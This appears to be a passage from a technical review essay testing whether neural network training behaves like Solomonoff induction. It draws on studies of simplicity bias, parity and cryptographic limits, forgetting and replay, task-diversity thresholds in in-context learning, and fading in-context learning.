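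The same pattern appears in published language models. Gu and colleagues tested the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families on factual questions, using Wikipedia page views to estimate how often each fact occurs in training data. Within each family, larger models generally reached 60% accuracy at a lower level of popularity than smaller ones did.

Tests with rare words give less clear evidence. *LongTail-Swap* (2025) reports that scores fall sharply from frequent to rare words. In *FreqBLiMP* (2026), rare words made sentences less probable but only modestly reduced the models' accuracy at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Rare words are an imperfect proxy for rare tasks, since a model can learn the grammar from sentences with common words.

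## Does gradient descent prefer short programs?

Gradient descent seems to favour simple functions, at least in small networks, mainly because they take up much more of the space of possible weights than complicated ones. But it cannot find every short program, and for some data no efficient training method could. This matters most for fine-tuning, which the proof about Bayesian mixtures doesn't cover because fine-tuning changes the weights. The Solomonoff account applies to fine-tuning only if the training run itself favours short programs, as the universal prior does.

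### Free bits

Suppose a machine reads strings of exactly 20 bits and ignores everything after an end marker. If a function has a 6-bit description, marker included, the other 14 bits are free, so 16,384 strings compute it. A function with a 16-bit description leaves 4 bits free and has only 16 strings. If we pick one of the 2^20 strings at random, we get the first function with probability 2^(−6) and the second with probability 2^(−16). The universal prior would give them these same weights, although here every string was equally likely.

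*How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues, 2024) uses an example of this kind to explain why random weights favour simple functions. The preference comes entirely from the ignored bits. If the machine accepted only strings that stop at the marker, each function would have one string, and all functions would be equally likely.

Similarly, some of a network's weights may not affect its output. When a hidden neuron's outgoing weight is zero, its incoming weights have no effect. Suppose a network has 100 inputs, 100 hidden neurons and one yes-or-no output, and each weight has 16 possible values, or 4 bits. If a function needs only 2 hidden neurons, the network can compute it with those neurons' 200 incoming weights and all 100 outgoing weights fixed, 98 of them at zero. The other 9,800 weights can take any value.

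| Hidden neurons needed | Fixed weights | Free weights | Share of all weight settings, at least | Examples that suffice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 300 | 9,800 | 2^(−1,200) | 8,400 |
| 20 | 2,100 | 8,000 | 2^(−8,400) | 58,300 |
| 100 | 10,100 | 0 | 2^(−40,400) | 280,100 |

The last column applies a theorem that Buzaglo and colleagues prove about a procedure called guess and check, which draws random weights until the network gets every training example right. If random weights compute the true function with probability p, then

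N = ( ln(1/p) + 3 ln(2/δ) ) / ε

examples are enough for an error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. (The table uses ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05.) The procedure needs about 1/p draws to hit the true function, so in effect it chooses among 1/p candidates, and the number of examples this takes grows with the logarithm of 1/p.

The theorem holds for any way of drawing the weights, so it also applies to transfer. Suppose earlier tasks have already set the incoming weights of the 20 neurons in the second row. Learning a new task that uses the same neurons then means setting only the 100 outgoing weights, and about 2,900 examples suffice instead of 58,300.

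Real networks are harder to assess. ResNet50, a standard image classifier, has an error of about 25% on ImageNet. The theorem can account for this only if there is a network that labels the images correctly with a twentieth as many channels in each layer and about 159,000 weights in total. Buzaglo and colleagues cannot check whether such a network exists, because ordinary training might fail to find it.

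Guess and check is also impractical, since the first row of the table could require 2^1,200 draws. Chiang and colleagues (2023) used it with at most a few dozen training examples and found that the resulting networks generalised about as well as trained ones. The theorem implies that, with enough examples, only a tiny fraction of the weight settings that fit the data generalise badly. Gradient descent would generalise badly only if it were biased towards that fraction, and Buzaglo and colleagues leave open when this happens.

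A small network also differs from a short program. Ebtekar and colleagues note that small networks can encode small circuits. But a circuit has no loops, so a short program that runs for a long time may need an enormous circuit. They consider it an open question whether gradient descent's preference extends to all short programs.

### Simple functions of seven bits

In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) measured the preference directly, using yes-or-no functions of seven bits. Each function is a table of 128 answers, so there are 2^128 of them. They gave random weights to a network with 10 layers of 40 neurons, recorded which function it computed, and repeated this 100 million times. They measured each function's complexity K by how well a Lempel–Ziv compressor, which looks for repeated strings, shrinks its table.

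With a standard spread of random weights (σ = 1), the probability that the network produced a given function fell roughly as 2^(−K), where K is the function's complexity. The number of functions with complexity K grows as 2^K, so the network was about as likely to produce a function of high complexity as one of low complexity. With a much wider spread (σ = 8), the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as probable as the average function, but complex functions outnumber simple ones by so much that the network almost always produced a complex one.

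The researchers then trained both networks on 64 of the 128 answers until the networks got all 64 right, and tested them on the rest. They repeated this from 1,000 random starting points. As the No Free Lunch theorems imply, a learner that picked at random among the functions that fit did no better than chance. On simple targets, the σ = 1 network made far fewer errors than the σ = 8 network, while on very complex targets both did poorly. To generalise well, a network therefore needs a preference for simplicity that is strong enough to offset the growing number of functions at higher complexity.

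This experiment also tests whether gradient descent behaves like Bayesian learning. For each level of complexity, Mingard and colleagues multiplied its probability under random weights by the chance that the best functions at that level would fit the training data. The result closely predicted how complex the trained networks' functions would be, for several targets and training set sizes. In an earlier version of the paper, *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), they trained networks on 1,000 images of handwritten digits and 5,000 small photographs. A wider spread of starting weights again led to more errors, but these problems were too large for the Bayesian calculation.

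The experiment measures complexity by Lempel–Ziv compression, which would rate a random-looking table as highly complex even if a short program could print it. The results therefore show only that networks favour tables with visible repetition, which is narrower than Solomonoff's preference for short programs. Mingard and colleagues say that much more work is needed to tell whether the connection to Solomonoff induction is superficial or profound.

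### An error bound for changing data

In *From SLT to AIT*, Bushnaq (2025) derives a bound for Bayesian learning on networks that resembles Solomonoff's. The derivation starts with a computable version of the ideal. Take all programs of T bits, give each the same prior weight, and stop any program that uses more than s memory cells or t steps. Each program receives an input and gives the probability that its label is 1. Because short programs leave free bits, they again get more weight. For every program p that runs within the limits,

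expected loss of the mixture ≤ C(p) + expected loss of p

where C(p) is the length of the shortest program that makes the same predictions within the limits. The mixture no longer has to do as well as the true source, which may be too slow to run, but it does nearly as well as the best fast predictor with a short description. The choice of machine still adds a constant, and a program may also need somewhat more time and memory on another machine.

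For networks, Bushnaq replaces the programs with all settings of the weights inside a large box, again equally likely. The learner averages the predictions of all of them and updates by Bayes' rule after each label. For any setting w, any tolerance ε and any number of examples N,

expected loss of the learner ≤ C(w, ε) + Nε + expected loss of w

C(w, ε) is −log₂ of the fraction of the box where the network's predictions match those of w to within ε bits on every possible input. We need the tolerance because weights are real numbers, so an exact match could take infinitely many bits to specify. If a fraction 2^(−500) of the box matches w to within 0.001 bits, then the learner's total loss over 10,000 examples is at most 500 + 10,000 × 0.001 = 510 bits more than that of w.

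Bushnaq assumes that the labels are binary and come from some probabilistic program, but assumes nothing about the inputs. Singular learning theory, an established theory of Bayesian learning on networks, assumes that all inputs are independent draws from one distribution. It therefore predicts little about a classifier that learned from photographs of animals outdoors and now receives photographs taken indoors. Bushnaq's bound covers both sets of photographs. But it requires a match on every input, not just on average, which usually leaves a smaller share of the box and a larger C.

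The bound limits the total loss of a learner that keeps updating throughout, so all 510 bits of extra loss could fall on the first indoor photographs. It does not apply to a network whose weights are frozen before the change, which could repeat the same mistake forever. It is also useful only if a single setting of the weights predicts well both indoors and outdoors.

The derivation also works for other priors, so for transfer we can use the weights' probabilities after pre-training as the prior for the next task. In the twelve-task example, suppose the settings that solve the twelfth task start with 2^(−1,050) of the probability, and the first eleven tasks raise this to 2^(−50). The extra loss on the twelfth task is then at most about 50 bits. This kind of argument could explain why pre-training helps fine-tuning, but it applies to a learner that averages over every setting of the weights.

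The derivation doesn't show that networks and programs share the same prior. Bushnaq expects that a mixture of programs can do nearly as well as Bayesian learning on any network, since a program can simulate the network. The Solomonoff account requires the converse, that Bayesian learning on a network can do nearly as well as a mixture of programs. Bushnaq thinks this is probably false for arbitrary designs. For example, the derivation counts a family of polynomials as a "network", but such a family is unlikely to behave like a mixture of programs. Bushnaq tried to prove the converse for transformers that write out intermediate steps, which can simulate a general-purpose computer. The attempt ran into difficulty because unused weights interfere with the computation unless they have particular values, so each bit of program required more than one bit of weights.

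### Solutions that gradient descent can reach

Gradient descent moves in small steps from one random setting of the weights, rather than averaging over the whole box. Lucius Bushnaq, Kaarel and Dmitry debate how much this matters in *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?*, a discussion of slides in which Bushnaq presented the volume argument as a rough explanation of why deep learning works.

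Both critics give the example of parity. Each input is a string of, say, 100 random bits, and the label records whether an odd number of ones appears in some hidden subset of positions. The subset takes 100 bits to specify, so a Bayesian learner loses at most about 100 bits in total. Linear algebra can find the subset quickly from slightly more than 100 examples. But a guess that is wrong about one position matches the labels exactly half the time, just like a guess that is wrong about all of them. When the subset is large, gradient descent gets almost no information about which way to move.

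Dmitry concludes that what a network learns depends heavily on "findability". Gradient descent favours simple solutions only among those it can reach by small changes from the current one, so there has to be a path of gradual improvement from a random start. Kaarel compares gradient descent to evolution, which has had difficulty producing the wheel although the idea is simple. Bushnaq accepts that findability matters and calls the slides a simplified first sketch, but argues that many local steps can eventually produce a system that reasons, which can then find solutions that no local step would reach.

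This suggests that pre-training has a benefit the ideal predictor would never need. According to Dmitry, a network that has already learned some language and logic can solve parity in a reasonable time by a less direct route. Earlier tasks can therefore help gradient descent find a solution without shortening its description, much as a teacher's intermediate problems speed up Levin search.

Kaarel also questions the Bayesian side of the comparison. Networks trained by gradient descent generalise fairly well, but Kaarel knows of no good evidence that exact Bayesian learning on the same networks would. Kaarel's tentative calculations suggest that, in the limit of infinitely wide layers, Bayesian learning resembles fitting a curve with fixed features. This kind of fitting doesn't learn intermediate steps, so it has little in common with a search over programs.

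The discussion also includes a point in favour of the analogy, from work by Dmitry and others on how networks learn the operations of mathematical groups. Kaarel describes an emerging picture in which the trained network adds up the outputs of many small circuits, each only somewhat better than chance. This resembles Solomonoff's averaging over all the programs that fit, although the circuits compensate for one another's weaknesses in a way that independent hypotheses would not.

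Mingard and colleagues found that gradient descent closely matches the Bayesian prediction, but their evidence comes from tables of 128 answers. The match cannot hold for every simple function once the inputs are long, and parity is a counterexample.

### Short programs hidden by cryptography

Gradient descent fails to learn parity, although another fast method succeeds. But no fast method can learn pseudorandom functions if standard cryptography is secure. Such a function takes a secret key and an input, and returns a bit that looks like a coin toss to anyone without the key. The program is short because it needs only a fixed procedure and a key of, say, 128 bits.

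A Bayesian learner would almost certainly need only 140 labelled examples to identify the key, because each one rules out about half of the remaining keys. A large enough network can also represent the function, since someone who knew the key could write both it and the procedure into the weights.

Training cannot find those weights in a reasonable time. Suppose a training method ran in polynomial time (a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the key's length) and predicted new labels noticeably better than chance. Anyone could then tell the function's output from real coin tosses by training on some of the bits and checking whether the method predicted the others with more than 50% accuracy. Cryptographers believe that no efficient test can tell the two apart. This applies to every efficient training method and every network design, not just gradient descent.

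If twelve tasks used the same secret key, the ideal predictor would learn it during the first task and need almost no data for the other eleven. An efficiently trained network would still be guessing on the twelfth, so there would be no transfer even though the conditional complexity K(y|x) would be close to zero. A small K(y|x) therefore implies transfer only if the learner can find the shared structure in the time available.

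### Universal induction with a time limit

One way to allow for this is to count only programs that run quickly. The time-bounded complexity of a string, Kᵗ(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints it within t steps. Unlike K(x), we can compute it by running every short enough program for t steps, but this takes exponentially long.

Hirahara and Nanashima (2025), in *Complexity-Theoretic Inductive Inference*, prove that if a fast algorithm could approximate this quantity, there would also be a fast universal predictor. The algorithm's estimate would have to lie between K(x) and roughly Kᵗ(x). Suppose that a randomised program of s bits generates a sequence of m strings in t steps. If m is at least a constant times s/(ε²δ), then in all but a fraction δ of rounds, on average, the predictor's probabilities for the next string are within ε of the true ones. (The distance is the largest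 difference in the probability of any event.)

The predictor splits the past into an earlier part, the "advice" that programs can read, and a later part, the "context" to continue. This looks a lot like pre-training followed by a prompt, although no neural network does the calculation.

The data required grows with program length, as in Solomonoff's theory, so shared structure still saves data. With ε and δ both at 0.1, the single 1,600-bit program for twelve tasks needs 1.6 million rounds times the constant, whereas twelve separate programs of 1,050 bits need a total of 12.6 million times the same constant. But the guarantee applies to a randomly chosen round. If the tasks are equally long, the twelfth makes up 8.3% of the rounds, so the predictor could get every round of that task wrong and stay within its 10% allowance. The time guarantee is also weak, because it involves t^(1/δ), which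 here is the tenth power of the program's running time.

The theorem's assumption is also probably false. Hirahara and Nanashima explain that inductive inference is efficiently solvable on average only if one-way functions do not exist. Cryptography depends on these functions, and most cryptographers think they exist. If they do, a real network must be good at learning some kinds of short program and not others.

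### What a learner with limited time can extract

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose measuring data by what a learner with limited computing power can extract from it. Among models within that limit, they look for the one that gives the shortest total description of the data, and they divide that description into two parts. The information in the model is the data's epiplexity (short for "epistemic complexity"), and the remaining unpredictability is its time-bounded entropy.

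The output of a good pseudorandom generator has low Kolmogorov complexity because a short program can produce it. But to a learner with limited time, it looks almost entirely random and has very little structure to extract. The same holds for files full of random passwords.

A simple way to estimate epiplexity is to plot the loss during training and take the area between the curve and its final level. If the loss falls steadily from 8 bits per symbol to 2 over a million symbols, the area is 3 million bits. On random passwords, the loss starts high and barely falls, so the area is close to zero.

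By this measure, computation can add useful information to data. In Conway's Game of Life, a few simple rules update a grid of cells. An observer with unlimited time could run the rules, but one with limited time does better by learning the patterns that emerge, such as small shapes that travel across the grid. A model can therefore contain more structure than the program that generated its training data.

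This helps explain why training on the output of random programs helps real networks, although it would barely help the ideal predictor. Finzi and colleagues suggest that training on structured data builds circuits inside the network that later tasks can reuse, even seemingly unrelated ones. One example is the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current symbol and copies what came next. This fits the finding that warm-up training on brackets raised benchmark scores only when it improved retrieval from far back in the text.

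Finzi and colleagues also find that epiplexity tends to be higher for data that lead to better performance on new kinds of task, and they use it to explain why pre-training on text transfers more broadly than pre-training on images. But they stress that epiplexity measures how much structure a model has extracted, not whether that structure is relevant to a given task. A million low-speed wing simulations could have high epiplexity, and a network trained on them could still learn nothing about shock waves.

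## What happens in real training that the ideal predictor has no counterpart for?

In real training, the result depends on the order of the data, learning new tasks can erase what the network learned from old ones, and a network can lose a general ability while its training loss is still falling. Much of this happens because a network keeps only its current weights, while the ideal predictor keeps its whole history and every program that fits that history. Only some of these effects are close to what a Bayesian learner would do.

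### The order of the examples

Suppose a coin gives ten heads and ten tails. A Bayesian learner with a uniform prior gives heads a probability of 11/22 = 1/2 on the next flip, whatever the order of the earlier flips, because it multiplies their probabilities together. Now suppose a network has only one weight, which is its predicted probability of heads. After each flip, gradient descent on squared error moves this weight a fraction of the way towards the outcome, say a tenth. Starting from 0.5, the weight ends at 0.71 if all the tails come first and at 0.29 if all the heads do. Each step reduces the influence of every earlier flip by a tenth, so the latest flips count most.

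Engineers limit this effect by shuffling the data and taking smaller steps towards the end of training. They can't fully use either method in fine-tuning, because the new data necessarily come last.

Shuffling isn't always best, either. In *When Context Sticks*, Rød, Streit and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on linear and quadratic functions in sequential, mixed and random curricula, then gave them prompts that switched abruptly from linear examples to quadratic ones. The more linear examples came first, the worse the models predicted the quadratic function, and further quadratic examples helped less and less. That alone is consistent with Bayesian prediction, since a predictor that has rarely seen a switch has good reason to expect more of the same. But models trained in sequence on the target kind of function recovered fastest, and those trained in random order were the least robust.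 A Bayesian learner that treats examples as exchangeable would have recovered equally fast after all three curricula, to the extent that they contained the same examples.

In the Solomonoff account, we can attribute order dependence to the approximation gap, but this doesn't predict which order will work best. To predict that, we need to know which solutions gradient descent can reach from the current parameters, and those don't depend on the prior over programs.

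### Forgetting and replay

When an old task returns after a long stretch of other data, the ideal predictor loses at most a few tens of bits, plus a constant, compared with a predictor that never left the task. Networks can lose far more, and Bethune, Grangier and colleagues measured how much across 1,500 fine-tuning runs in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025). They pre-trained language models of 41 million to 1.27 billion weights on web text, then fine-tuned them on 300,000 to 30 million tokens from one of twelve sources, including emails, code and mathematics problems. In some runs they mixed a share p of pre-training text back into the fine-tuning data, which is called replay. They assessed each model when it did best on unseen data from the new source.

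Without replay, predictions on pre-training text could get much worse, especially in the smaller models. With p = 1%, forgetting nearly disappeared in many runs, and performance on the new source hardly changed. This formula predicts the loss on pre-training text after fine-tuning with an average error of about 0.5%:

loss after = loss before + A × D^β / ((1 + Bp) × N)^α + E

D is the number of fine-tuning tokens, N is the number of weights, and the other letters are constants fitted separately for each source. B measures how effective replay is. By the fitted values, 1% replay divides the middle term by about 28 for mathematics problems, by 5 for code and by only 2 for Wikipedia, which resembles the pre-training text and causes less forgetting even without replay. E, about 0.05 for every source, isn't really forgetting, because Bethune and colleagues fine-tuned with larger steps than those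 at the end of pre-training, which would raise the loss a little even if all the data were pre-training text.

In one run, the model reached its best point after about 600,000 tokens of replayed text. Even the smallest model had pre-trained on 5.1 billion tokens, so the replayed text was about 0.01% of the original data or less. That is far too little to reteach the model what it knew. The replay must instead have kept gradient descent from overwriting knowledge already in the weights.

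Whether the account can explain this depends on which system is the inductor. If it is the trained model, replay makes sense, because a network approaches the best predictor for its current training mixture. Pure fine-tuning gives the old tasks no weight in that mixture, and replay at 1% restores some. But if the inductor is the training run, as it has to be to explain the gains in the wing study, the old data are already part of its history. It should not need a repeated sample of them to keep predicting them well.

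### Competition between tasks

Larger models forget less. In the fitted formula, the middle term is 2 to 6.5 times smaller for a model with ten times as many weights, depending on the source. The larger models had also pre-trained on proportionally more text, so this isn't purely an effect of size. Bethune and colleagues suggest that small models have to divide their capacity between tasks, while large ones can learn a new task and keep most of what they knew.

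Limited capacity probably explains some interference. Heurtel-Depeiges and colleagues' small transformers compressed text less well when they also had to learn images or audio. Bethune and colleagues found milder interference when they fine-tuned a model on a small set of company emails. Replaying a little pre-training data improved predictions on new emails, apparently by discouraging the model from memorising the ones it was trained on, but replaying too much made the predictions worse. The Solomonoff account can accommodate this kind of negative transfer, because a predictor with limited memory has to give up accuracy on some data to learn the rest.

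But limited capacity can't fully explain forgetting. If a model trained with 1% replay keeps its old knowledge and learns the new source just as well, it has room for both. Without replay, the same model overwrites the old knowledge because nothing in the training objective rewards keeping it.

### A threshold in the number of training tasks

A network trained on a limited set of tasks could learn only those tasks, or a general method that also works on new ones. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) studies which of these happens in a setting where the ideal predictor for each case is known exactly. Each task is a hidden list w of eight numbers. The network sees up to 16 inputs with their outputs and has to predict the next output. Each output is the sum of the input's eight coordinates, weighted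 by w, plus noise. The researchers drew a pool of M lists from a bell curve and trained transformers only on tasks from that pool.

The best predictor for the pool estimates the hidden list as a weighted average of the lists in it:

estimate = Σ wᵢ exp(−Sᵢ / 2σ²) / Σ exp(−Sᵢ / 2σ²)

Here Sᵢ is the total squared error of list i on the examples so far, and σ² is the variance of the noise. The best predictor for *all* lists from the bell curve is ridge regression, which does not use the pool but fits the examples directly while pulling the estimate slightly towards zero.

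With up to about 64 tasks, the transformers matched the pool predictor and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, they moved towards ridge regression. The effect of training on more sequences per task changed at a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Below it, the extra data moved the transformers closer to the pool predictor, but above it, they moved closer to ridge regression, even though the pool predictor has a lower training loss.

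Imprecise memory of the pool doesn't explain this. Raventós and colleagues replaced each list in the pool predictor with a small cloud of similar lists, but even with the best cloud size, the predictor did worse on new tasks than the transformers. The threshold also only roughly doubled each time the length of the lists doubled, while the volume of possible tasks grows exponentially with that length.

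This partly supports the Solomonoff account. A Bayesian mixture over the training tasks gives every other task zero probability, and no data can change that, yet these networks solved such tasks. A prior over programs could explain why, because it gives shorter programs more weight. A program that draws eight numbers from a bell curve is short, while one that contains a pool of 32,768 lists has to store 262,144 numbers. The ideal predictor should favour the general rule until the longer program predicts the data well enough to outweigh its extra length.

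Above the threshold, more training took networks further from the Bayesian mixture over their training tasks, which conflicts with the proof that training pushes them towards it. Raventós and colleagues conclude that Bayesian inference over the training tasks cannot fully explain in-context learning. A prior over programs also cannot explain a *permanent* threshold. The number of bits needed to store the pool is fixed, while the evidence for it grows with every sequence, so the ideal predictor must eventually switch to the pool however many tasks it contains.

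### Is the threshold permanent?

Later studies disagree. Raventós and colleagues trained a smaller transformer for up to 2 million steps, and it still didn't shift towards the pool when the number of training tasks was above its threshold. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) reports that the time needed to memorise the tasks grows without limit as their number approaches about 7,000, in proportion to 1/(7,000 − number of tasks)². Memorising 6,300 tasks would therefore take about 25 times as long as memorising 3,500. The researchers hypothesise that above the critical number a model keeps generalising however long it is trained. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) finds that a sharp transition also occurs when the training tasks have structure, and that its position doesn't depend on the test tasks.

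Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, dispute the idea that models with many training tasks only become more general. In their experiments, even these models drifted slowly towards the pool predictor. They explain the drift with a Bayesian model of training itself, in which the network's predictions are a blend of the pool predictor and the general one. After N training steps, the log odds in favour of the pool predictor are

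γ N^(1−α) × ΔL − ln 2 × ( K_pool^β − K_general^β )

ΔL is how much lower the pool predictor's average loss is on the training data. K_pool and K_general are the complexities of the two predictors, estimated by compressing the code and data each one needs. Early in training, the complexity term dominates and the network behaves like the general predictor. It switches to behaving like the pool predictor once the loss term outweighs the complexity term. With more tasks, the pool takes longer to describe and its loss advantage is smaller, so the switch happens much later. If the two predictors are nearly identical on the training data, the switch may not happen within any practical amount of training.

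This is the most direct use of a program-length prior to predict how a network trains. With three fitted constants (α, β and γ), the model predicted the transformers' outputs almost perfectly on regression, classification and a task about drawing coloured balls from urns. In regression, it accounted for 97% of the variance.

The constants also show where training departs from Bayes' rule. A Bayesian learner's evidence grows in proportion to N, but in training it grows as N^(1−α). If α were 1/2, four times the data would provide only twice the evidence. Wider networks had a smaller exponent β and memorised more, so the penalty on complexity depends on the architecture as well as program length.

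### Counting parameters instead of program length

Cagnetta and Christensen (2026) get similar behaviour in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* without estimating program length. Their tasks extend the earlier coin example to dice. Each of D dice has K faces and its own random biases, and a document is a series of T rolls of one die. The general rule adds one to each face's count before computing its share of the total, just as the coin rule gives 8/12 after seven heads in ten flips. The specialised predictor uses the known biases of the D dice to infer which one is being rolled.

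They calculate how fast a Bayesian learner that knows D and K, but not the biases, would specialise. After N documents its average extra loss per roll, compared with the specialised predictor, is about

D(K − 1) / (2NT) nats

The numerator is the number of biases to be learned, which is 15,872 for D = 512 dice with K = 32 faces, and NT is the total number of rolls. To learn the add-one rule, a network has to estimate only about K² = 1,024 numbers, however many dice there are, so it learns this general rule first when D is large. One-layer transformers followed both predictions, with no fitted constants. As they specialised, they got worse on new dice.

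So losing a general ability can be good Bayesian behaviour for a learner whose prior assumes exactly D dice. Solomonoff's predictor, however, always keeps some weight on the hypothesis that the old pattern has just ended, so on a new die it would incur a few tens of bits of extra loss, plus a constant, before returning to the add-one rule. With 32 dice of 64 faces, the transformers' predictions on a new die stayed worse than uniform guessing for all 128 rolls.

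Program length and parameter count mostly agree in these experiments, because a larger pool is longer by either measure. Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, describe a case where simplicity of another kind matters more. They analysed the regression task for kernel machines, which combine a fixed set of features and cannot learn new ones. These learn the pool predictor in stages, starting with its simplest polynomial terms:

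1. They predict from the average of all the training tasks.
2. They learn terms of degree three, which multiply each example's input by its output and add up the results. This gives a rough estimate of the hidden list, whether or not it is in the pool.
3. They learn terms of higher degree, which depend on finer statistics of the pool and pull the estimate towards the nearest training task.

On this view, the general rule is an unfinished version of the pool predictor. The key factor is how closely the pool's statistics match a bell curve, and adding tasks helps mainly by improving the match. Turnbull and Simon tested this with a pool of only four tasks, each a list of three numbers, chosen to average zero and vary equally in all directions. A network with fixed random features learned to solve new tasks almost perfectly and still had not memorised the four after a billion training sequences.

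A program-length prior would predict something very different. Storing twelve numbers takes perhaps 120 bits. The network predicted only one output per sequence, after 96 examples, so knowing the pool would save about 0.02 bits each time. Even so, the ideal predictor's savings would make up for the 120 bits after roughly 5,000 sequences. At least for this kind of network, polynomial degree is a much better guide than program length to what the network learns first.

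The result also holds to some extent in transformers. Turnbull and Simon trained 12-layer transformers on pools of 256 tasks each and adjusted the pools' fourth-order statistics, which measure how often extreme values occur compared with a bell curve. With the ordinary pool, the models generalised and then memorised. Reducing the mismatch in these statistics to 0.3 of its usual size delayed memorisation, and removing it kept the models generalising throughout training. Wurgaft and colleagues' model could account for this only if the adjustment had greatly changed the pool's compressed length or its advantage in loss. Turnbull and Simon found that small differences between the pool predictors did not explain when memorisation began.

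### In-context learning that fades

*The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to clearly document the loss of a general ability in a setting with no obvious cause for it. Each transformer was given eight labelled images of handwritten characters and had to predict the label of a ninth. Three of the eight always belonged to the same class as the ninth, so the network could copy the label from the context. The 1,600 classes also kept the same labels throughout training, so it could memorise them instead. To see which it was doing, the researchers tested it on sequences with randomly reassigned labels, where only copying works.

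Copying appeared first and then faded over tens of millions of training steps, while the training loss kept falling. An earlier study had stopped after 500,000 steps, before copying peaked. Deeper networks did no better. Using more classes slowed the decline, and so did making some classes much more common than others, as some words are in natural language. A penalty on large weights stopped the decline throughout training, but the network then memorised little or nothing.

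This is harder for the Solomonoff account to explain than the regression results, where the pool predictor does have a lower loss. Copying and memorising both solve the training task here, and a program that copies is much shorter than one that stores 1,600 labels. Nothing in the training data would lead the ideal predictor to shift weight to the longer program.

Singh and colleagues suspect that memorising gives a slightly lower loss because a transformer cannot copy perfectly, as its attention spreads some weight over images that don't match. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) supports this. When the query image matched one in the context, the long-run bias towards memorised information disappeared and in-context learning persisted. The account can therefore still hold if "program" means something this particular network can run accurately,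 but then much of the explanation depends on the network's design.

Competition between the two strategies inside the network also seems to contribute. In Singh and colleagues' experiments, wider networks kept copying for longer. Width did not consistently help when copying was the only way to solve the task, so the wider networks probably kept copying because they had more room for both strategies, not because they were better at copying.

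None of those experiments used large language models, and the evidence from such models is mixed. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) tested whether checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B could retrieve a label by class from the context. The model could do this after 630 billion training tokens and still could after 3.9 trillion. But *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) found that a checkpoint of OLMo3-32B at 4.5 trillion tokens consistently generalised better than one at 4.9 trillion. Apertus models switched back and forth between memorised patterns and in-context learning during training, even though their scores on common benchmarks stayed stable.

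A Bayesian learner can also switch between hypotheses, but if the true source is among them, its confidence in each one eventually settles. The Apertus results cover a finite training run, so they don't strictly contradict this, but they look more like noise from gradient descent than a steady accumulation of evidence.

### Does pre-training add information or make optimisation easier?

Earlier data can help the ideal predictor only by giving it information about the new task. A network can also benefit because pre-training gives gradient descent better starting weights. If pre-training only speeds up optimisation, a network trained from scratch on the same task data should eventually catch up, which the information explanation doesn't predict.

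*Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training* (He, Girshick and Dollár, 2018) found that networks learning to detect objects in photographs from random starting weights matched networks pre-trained on ImageNet when trained for longer. This held even with a tenth of the usual training images. But with only about a thousand images, the networks trained from scratch did much worse, which suggests that pre-training supplies information that matters when task data are scarce. The wing study fits this pattern, since longer training from scratch did not close the gap there.

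If the network catches up, we know the task data contained enough information. A failure to catch up is harder to interpret, because the data might have supported a good solution that the network couldn't find.

*Scaling Laws for Transfer* (Hernandez et al., 2021) expresses the benefit of pre-training as an amount of data. If a language model pre-trained on English reaches a certain loss after fine-tuning on 1 million tokens of Python code, and an untrained model of the same size needs 5 million, then pre-training was worth 4 million tokens of Python. When Python data were scarce, this figure grew with model size and the amount of Python data. It grew much more slowly than the Python data, however, so pre-training supplied a smaller share of the total as the Python data increased. The measure is useful to engineers, but it can't separate the benefit of information from the benefit of easier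 optimisation.

Hernandez and colleagues also found that pre-training can hurt small models. When these models had plenty of Python data, pre-training left them with a higher loss than training from scratch, as if their weights had become too fixed to adapt fully. The ideal predictor doesn't have this problem because its penalty for irrelevant earlier data doesn't grow with the amount of new data.

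One way to separate the two effects is to compare the amount of text saved with the most that information alone could save. The warm-ups on sorting and brackets saved far more text than such short programs could replace, so they must work mainly through optimisation. The test is much less decisive for natural data, because nobody knows how much information a trillion words of text contain about a given task.

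The two effects may also have the same source. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) describes training on diverse tasks as a two-stage process, in which a network first learns the structure the tasks share and then learns their distinct parts much faster. Shared structure would shorten an ideal predictor's description of the tasks, and here it also speeds up gradient descent. If this is typical, faster optimisation is not always a competing explanation to the Solomonoff account, although the account doesn't predict it.

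### Learning from the context and from fine-tuning

The ideal predictor can take in a fact only by adding it to its history. A language model can receive the same fact in its context or through fine-tuning, with different results. As *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* notes, Lampinen and colleagues (2025) found that language models often generalise more broadly from information in their context than from the same information in fine-tuning data. For example, a model fine-tuned on a statement about how one thing relates to another can fail to answer a question that reverses the relation, but it usually answers correctly when the statement is in its context.

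The review describes this as consistent with its Bayesian view. In its account, information in the context updates the model's beliefs about the current task using everything it learned in pre-training, while fine-tuning changes the prior and the hypotheses themselves and may fit them too closely to a narrow set of examples. This description is reasonable, but it implies that fine-tuning isn't Bayesian updating on the new data, which weakens the case for treating fine-tuning as a continuation of the same induction.

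Lampinen and colleagues also found a partial remedy. They had the model draw inferences from the statements in its context and added those inferences to the fine-tuning data, which improved generalisation. The model could already work out everything in the additions from the original statements, so they would barely have improved the ideal predictor's predictions.
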